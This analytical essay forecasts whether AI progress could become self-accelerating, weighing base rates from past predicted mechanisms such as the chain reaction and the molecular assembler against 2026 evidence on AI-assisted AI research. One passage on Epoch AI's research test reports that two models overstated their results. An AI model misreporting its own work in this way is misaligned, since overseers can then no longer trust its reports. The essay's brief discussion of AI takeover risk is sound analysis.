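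This result depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers who can code faster will shift their time to other things, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made coding more than eight times faster. If it substitutes well, they will spend more time on code, and the same increase implies a smaller speed-up per hour. The two effects nearly cancel, and Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about substitution.

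A bigger worry is that AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and that people may be writing programs they would not have bothered with before. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to about 2, but Kwa settles on roughly 2.5. Under Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole would then go about 1.7 times as fast if the chips stayed the same.

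The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

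According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace doubled with AI and would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with Kwa's estimate, although both figures are so uncertain that the agreement is partly luck. Lorica also notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

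Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR took no payment for the work and did not expect the result. It is established that AI assists with AI research. The redactions make it hard to say how large the effect is, but they are a weaker reason to doubt that it exists.

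### How much of the research AI can do

AI systems have become very good at research tasks with a clear right answer. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

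The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for METR often having only a few human attempts to go by, and sometimes no successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But people's speeds vary so much that an equally large error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

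AI models do less well on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested the most relevant skill, inventing a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent human invention, a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and tested AI models that had not been exposed to it. The models had to find their own improvement that worked as well, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated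 their results. Newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to it, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

One method is a small sample, and most human researchers would also fail to match a good recent paper on demand. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, where none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

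Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and the system did everything after that single request. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested many. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it, mainly because the system had so little computing power available.

Attempts to make programs improve themselves without human involvement have mostly stalled. Zhang and colleagues review programs that criticize and revise their own answers, which tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Programs that rewrite their own code have got further, but they still rely on tests chosen by people to determine whether a change is an improvement.

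AI can have new ideas. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The agents had a great advantage over an AI researcher, because a computer can check a proof with little computation. A computer can also score a new training method, but it may have to train a large model to do so. The computing bottleneck may therefore partly explain why AI has achieved more in mathematics than in AI research.

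Automation is partly established. AI systems can do most of the engineering, but nobody has shown that they can reliably choose what is worth engineering. That may change soon if the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, is right. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation doesn't explain how the models will acquire the judgement they lacked in METR's and Epoch AI's tests.

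### Is progress accelerating by itself?

New evidence comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's losses since 2022 and argued that developers should use loss to compare their models.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between) fell by 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

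This might be the start of an explosion, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use computing power it already had, all within months. If the steep line shows a company catching up, it should flatten out again, whereas a feedback loop should make it steeper. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

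Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI, gives Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but says it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

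The general capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's losses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step, and that loss doesn't capture this difference.

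Epoch AI had earlier found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently when companies began training models to reason at length. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A new training technique can cause a one-time speed-up like this without a feedback loop. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks its unreleased models rule this out.

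Even a steady acceleration would not settle the question, because AI companies keep adding chips. Kwa estimates that this growth is about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone multiplies the speed of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, every year. METR is confident that *faster* growth in computing does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but computing was growing throughout. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but that finding does not show what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped.

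The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) avoids this confusion. A system improves itself recursively only if its successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and the successor's successor with less again. Improvements can come faster even when each takes more work than the last, as long as resources grow fast enough. In the growth model, this happens when r is below 1 and companies keep buying chips. Nobody has shown that AI meets Sunehag's criterion, so whether its progress can become self-sustaining acceleration remains an open question.

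### The measurement that would settle it

For AI, the nearest equivalent of the neutron counts of 1939 is a measurement of how much software efficiency improves per unit of research effort when AI does the research and the number of chips stays the same. This quantity is r multiplied by the allowance for experiments, which can reduce an r of 1.4 to 0.77.

Falling loss isn't enough to calculate this number, because it measures only what the research achieved. AI companies would also have to record how much human work, AI work and experimental computing went into each improvement, just as physicists in 1939 had to know how many fissions they had caused as well as how many neutrons came out.

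Fermi's team tested small piles before building a large one, so it didn't have to calculate k from its separate factors. An AI company could do something similar. It could give a model a fixed set of chips and no human help, and measure how long the model takes to halve the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. It would then repeat the process with the improved model and the same chips. If each halving took less time than the one before, the self-improvement loop would be above its threshold at that scale. The test could still mislead if methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

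Present estimates are much too rough to replace such a test. Published figures for neutrons per fission ranged from 2.2 to 3.5, which was too wide a range to show whether natural uranium would work. Forethought's range for r is wider, from 0.4 to 3.6. Physicists also had to get their number right only once, whereas r can fall as the easy improvements run out or rise if someone finds a new approach, so a company would have to measure it every year.

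## What the base rates imply for recursive self-improvement

A forecaster could apply the record of predicted mechanisms to AI with a short argument:

1. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI is a predicted mechanism.
2. Between 29 and 64 percent of predicted mechanisms work, where the lower figure allows for forgotten failures.
3. Nobody has evidence about AI that is good enough to override this rate.

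If all of this is true, there is a 29 to 64 percent chance that AI progress will at some point keep getting faster without more people or chips.

The mechanism does meet the rule for entry. Good described the loop in print in 1965, and informed people can still reasonably doubt it. He didn't specify what result would prove him wrong, but later models do. In the model of Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements build on one another only if a "recursive reproduction number" is above 1:

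**R = χ × a / σ**

The parameter a is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later AI research. Some of that benefit is lost in testing, training and review, and χ is the share that reaches the next system. σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. An AI company could in principle measure all three and find that R is below 1.

The success rate is less reliable, since both the sample and the correction for forgotten failures are rough. The cases, which include a laser, a cloned sheep and a space elevator, also have little in common. AI would fit in such a varied group, but the group's success rate is weak evidence about any one member.

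### Rival classes

Self-sustaining acceleration also belongs to many other classes, which have different success rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, because an event's probability can depend on how someone classifies it. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, though people often associate it only with the frequency interpretation. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

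The most natural narrower class is threshold mechanisms. Among the fourteen cases, the chain reaction, the laser, fusion ignition and quantum error correction all crossed their thresholds, and ignition of the atmosphere did not. Laplace's rule gives 5/7, or 71 percent. Muon-catalysed fusion could count as a sixth case, since it fails to return enough energy to make the next muons. Including it lowers the estimate to 5/8, or 63 percent, which is almost the same as the 64 percent for the whole group, even though the narrower class excludes more than half the cases.

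Ambitious research goals are another possible reference class. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson used several classes for AGI, deliberately including some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. The class of technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build implied at least a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The class of changes as large as the rise of farming and industry, which are much rarer, implied at most 33 percent. His reviewers suggested other classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon, of which people have managed only the last. Davidson's percentages are for AGI, which might arrive without any self-sustaining acceleration.

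Predictions of a transformed world have the worst record. A writer on the forum LessWrong classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, and gave such beliefs a success rate of zero. But the rate is zero only if the Industrial Revolution is excluded. Promises of material abundance have done somewhat better. Fusion power and molecular assemblers have not delivered it, but electricity and artificial fertilizer delivered a good deal. This record is a reason to doubt grand consequences, but it is little evidence about whether a particular feedback loop works.

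Past forecasts about AI have mostly predicted dates that were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. AI systems have now done both, but beating the champion took 39 years. Someone who uses these forecasts as the reference class for recursive self-improvement should be fairly optimistic that it is feasible but expect it to arrive later than predicted.

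### "Reference class tennis"

Robin Hanson proposed a reference class that supports a much more dramatic forecast. He identified four periods of growth, each faster than the last. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farming societies doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these he projected that the next kind of economy would double every one to two weeks. The calculation is sensitive to small choices. The three earlier speed-ups were roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold, and dividing 15 years by each gives doubling times from about 3 to 14 weeks.

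Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis". He could answer Hanson by comparing self-improving AI to the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest an even sharper break with the past. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class and not the others. He suspects that people usually choose a conclusion first and then look for a class that supports it.

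Yudkowsky accepts base rates where there are many similar cases. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their history was a better guide than their plans because each essay was much like the last. Four growth periods spread over hundreds of millions of years are not similar to one another in this way.

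Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He thought people should compare how well grounded each side's concepts are and how well they have worked for others. Yudkowsky's forecast also does poorly on that test, because it depended on the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving", neither of which had much of a record in forecasting.

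Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. He thinks people often trust analogies because real reference classes have a good reputation. He also thought the *outside view*, meaning the record of similar cases, would be much more useful if people had seen many AGI take-offs. When someone told him that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen one, he thought this was exactly backwards.

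Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and a collection of them shows which one a person has to rely on to reach an extreme answer. But estimates can vary widely even within one class. For how often other species die out after a much more intelligent one appears, Freitas-Groff's estimates range from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent by the usual method or 0.5 percent by a geometric one.

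Base rates alone give a probability of self-sustaining acceleration below 10 percent only if the forecaster uses failed prophecies as the reference class or assumes that people remember successes about twenty times as readily as failures. They give a probability above 80 percent only if the forecaster ignores forgotten failures entirely and chooses a favourable reference class. Base rates are therefore a reasonable argument against near-certainty in either direction.

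### Traits that mattered in earlier cases

If we compare the cases trait by trait, we don't have to pick one reference class. The table shows the state of each mechanism at a time when people were seriously arguing about it.

| Trait | Flight, 1901 | Chain reaction, 1939 | Fusion power, 1958 | Assembler, 1992 | Self-sustaining AI progress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural example | Birds | None known | Partial: the Sun | Partial: the ribosome | Partial: human culture |
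| Calculation from known laws | Yes, with a wrong coefficient | Yes, with numbers missing | Yes, except for heat losses | Yes, except for the chemistry | No |
| Cheap experiments | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only on small models |
| Large funding | No | Not yet | Yes | No | Yes |

Human culture is a natural example of acceleration, because people use their tools and knowledge to make better tools and discover more. But the number of people has grown as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress takes an ever-increasing amount of research. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow. Culture is therefore a better precedent for AI systems that earn money to buy more chips than for AI systems that improve at an accelerating rate on the chips they already have.

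Evolution is a weaker example. It produced the human brain, which *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* treats as proof that general intelligence is possible, while allowing that only biological systems may be capable of it. But evolution never used those brains to design better ones. In any case, having a natural example made little difference among the fourteen mechanisms.

The lack of a calculation from known laws is a bigger disadvantage for recursive self-improvement. Szilard's formula for a chain reaction followed from how neutrons behave, and he lacked only the right numbers. Economists fit their formulas for AI research to past data, so the formulas may be wrong as well as the numbers.

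The cost of experiments best separates the earlier cases in the table. The Wrights and Szilard could measure what they needed with cheap equipment, while fusion researchers had to build a larger machine to learn how a larger plasma behaves. AI is in between, because a small model is cheap to train but may not behave like a large one. Four cases are too few to rely on this trait, though. Embryologists had fairly cheap equipment and still took 58 years to clone a mammal.

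### Updating on the evidence about AI

The standard way to adjust a base rate for evidence about a particular case uses odds:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the mechanism works than if it does not. A probability of 29 percent is odds of 0.41 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 1.23 to 1, or a probability of 55 percent.

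| Starting estimate | After evidence three times likelier if it works | After evidence three times likelier if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 55% | 12% |
| 64% | 84% | 37% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore still end up on opposite sides of 50 percent.

The best-established evidence is that AI already speeds up AI research, but this has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because AI would probably help researchers even if the loop could never sustain itself. Suppose the present speed-up had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the loop can sustain itself and a 60 percent chance if it can't. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises a prior of 29 percent to 38 percent and a prior of 64 percent to 73 percent. Burtsev makes the same point about fast progress in general, which can come from more chips or more people. A loop that has just passed its threshold may also be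 too slow at first to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop itself. In their basic model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

**direct effect + (effect on capability × effect on research) > 1**

The direct effect is how much a 1 percent gain in software efficiency changes the rate of further gains without help from AI. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. There is also a feedback loop, in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. By one calculation, the total effect passes 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, about three-fifths of that threshold.

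This is evidence that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but weak evidence about whether it ever will be. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, and Chicago Pile-1 was also below its threshold until the team added the last layer. Measurements inside one company could also miss a self-sustaining loop. Burtsev shows that companies that learn from one another can be above the threshold together even when none is above it alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1.

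*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, gives three other reasons for scepticism: systems that train on their own output without an outside check tend to get worse, computing and physical limits may prevent runaway growth, and current AI lacks the judgement to choose good research problems. The survey adds that none of this limits what AI can achieve when people direct its self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the loop may die out because developers can't produce good enough tests of new systems fast enough. The lack of judgement is the most serious of these problems for the mechanism, but this is a limit of present systems, and earlier gaps in AI's abilities have closed quickly.

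The evidence seems to favour the mechanism slightly, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps between 1 and 2. That would leave the estimate between 29 and 78 percent. Multiplying separate ratios for each encouraging report would be a mistake, because several rely on the same data from Anthropic.

People who read the same report also disagree about how much to trust it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions the redactions in METR's assessment and the fact that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the same two warnings but concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening, since AI agents now help with every part of reinforcement learning. Some of this disagreement is about words, because invertedpassion describes assistance, and a sceptic could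 accept all of it while doubting that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI goes further and finds it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research, because the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent this.

### Assembler or chain reaction?

There is a good case for comparing recursive self-improvement to the molecular assembler. Both proposals involve machines that make more or better machines, and their most spectacular predictions rely on repeated doubling. Drexler's calculations were mostly sound, but they left out the error rates of real reactions, which determine how much a machine can build. Models of an intelligence explosion similarly depend on returns to research that nobody has measured well. Both fields produced impressive early demonstrations of single steps. IBM's physicists positioned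 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but 37 years later nobody has built an assembler. AI systems that write excellent code may be just as far from running a research programme, if the judgement they lack turns out to be the hard part.

The comparison with the chain reaction is strongest if it starts in 1939 instead of 1933. By then physicists had seen uranium split, but they didn't know whether each fission would lead to at least one more. AI researchers are in a similar position, because AI demonstrably helps improve AI, but they don't know by how much. They also have the money and motive to keep trying, which Drexler never had. AI that falls short of the threshold for self-sustaining improvement is already useful for getting closer to it, whereas no assembler could help build the first one.

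On present evidence the chain reaction seems the better comparison, but it has one serious flaw. Improvements to an AI system probably get harder to find as they accumulate, whereas fissions in a reactor don't get harder to cause. A self-improvement loop can therefore drop back below its threshold after a period of fast progress, as it can in Burtsev's model. A laser behaves more like this, because its light grows rapidly and then levels off as it uses up the atoms that hold extra energy. If AI follows the same pattern, recursive self-improvement would count as physically feasible, but the practical gain could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

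### Dates

Good's prediction is now 61 years old. Of the eight mechanisms that worked, only flight and fusion took longer, but the long wait is not a strong reason to give up on it. In earlier cases, much of the wait was for a missing part, such as a light engine, and progress could be fast once that part arrived. Physicists built a reactor four years after the discovery of fission. If the missing part for AI is good research judgement, recursive self-improvement might start soon after AI acquires it, but we can't tell from past mechanisms when that will be.

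Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that experts usually disagreed about what would work right up to the demonstration, so continued disagreement is not a sign that a technology is far away. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first bomb to fail entirely. He also found that first versions are nearly always poor and then improve quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed within three weeks. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared. Korzekwa did not test these patterns rigorously, and thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

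If AI follows these patterns, the first self-sustaining loop will be weak and people will have some time to respond. The clearest exception Korzekwa found is the nuclear weapon, which was powerful from the first test because a huge, secret project had solved the practical problems in advance. AI companies also spend heavily and keep much of their work private, so AI may be another exception.

### Preparing for a ten percent chance

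A sensible response to a ten percent chance, like the one Fermi gave the chain reaction, also depends on the stakes. Suppose self-sustaining acceleration would cause 100 units of harm if nobody prepared for it, and a precaution would prevent 20 of them. The precaution would prevent an expected 2 units of harm if the chance of acceleration is ten percent, and about 13 if it is 64 percent. It is worthwhile at either estimate if its drawbacks equal 1 unit of harm, but only at the higher estimate if they equal 5.

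The disagreement about base rates therefore matters much more for measures with large downsides, such as a long halt to AI development, which would also delay the benefits, than for those with little downside, such as measuring the strength of the self-improvement loop inside AI companies.

Freitas-Groff argues that the risk from AGI is not a case of *Pascal's mugging*, the label some people use to dismiss arguments of this kind. In a Pascal's mugging, someone demands action by describing enormous stakes with a minute probability. In that collection of classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Ten percent is far from minute, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely fires. Compton reportedly set his limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.
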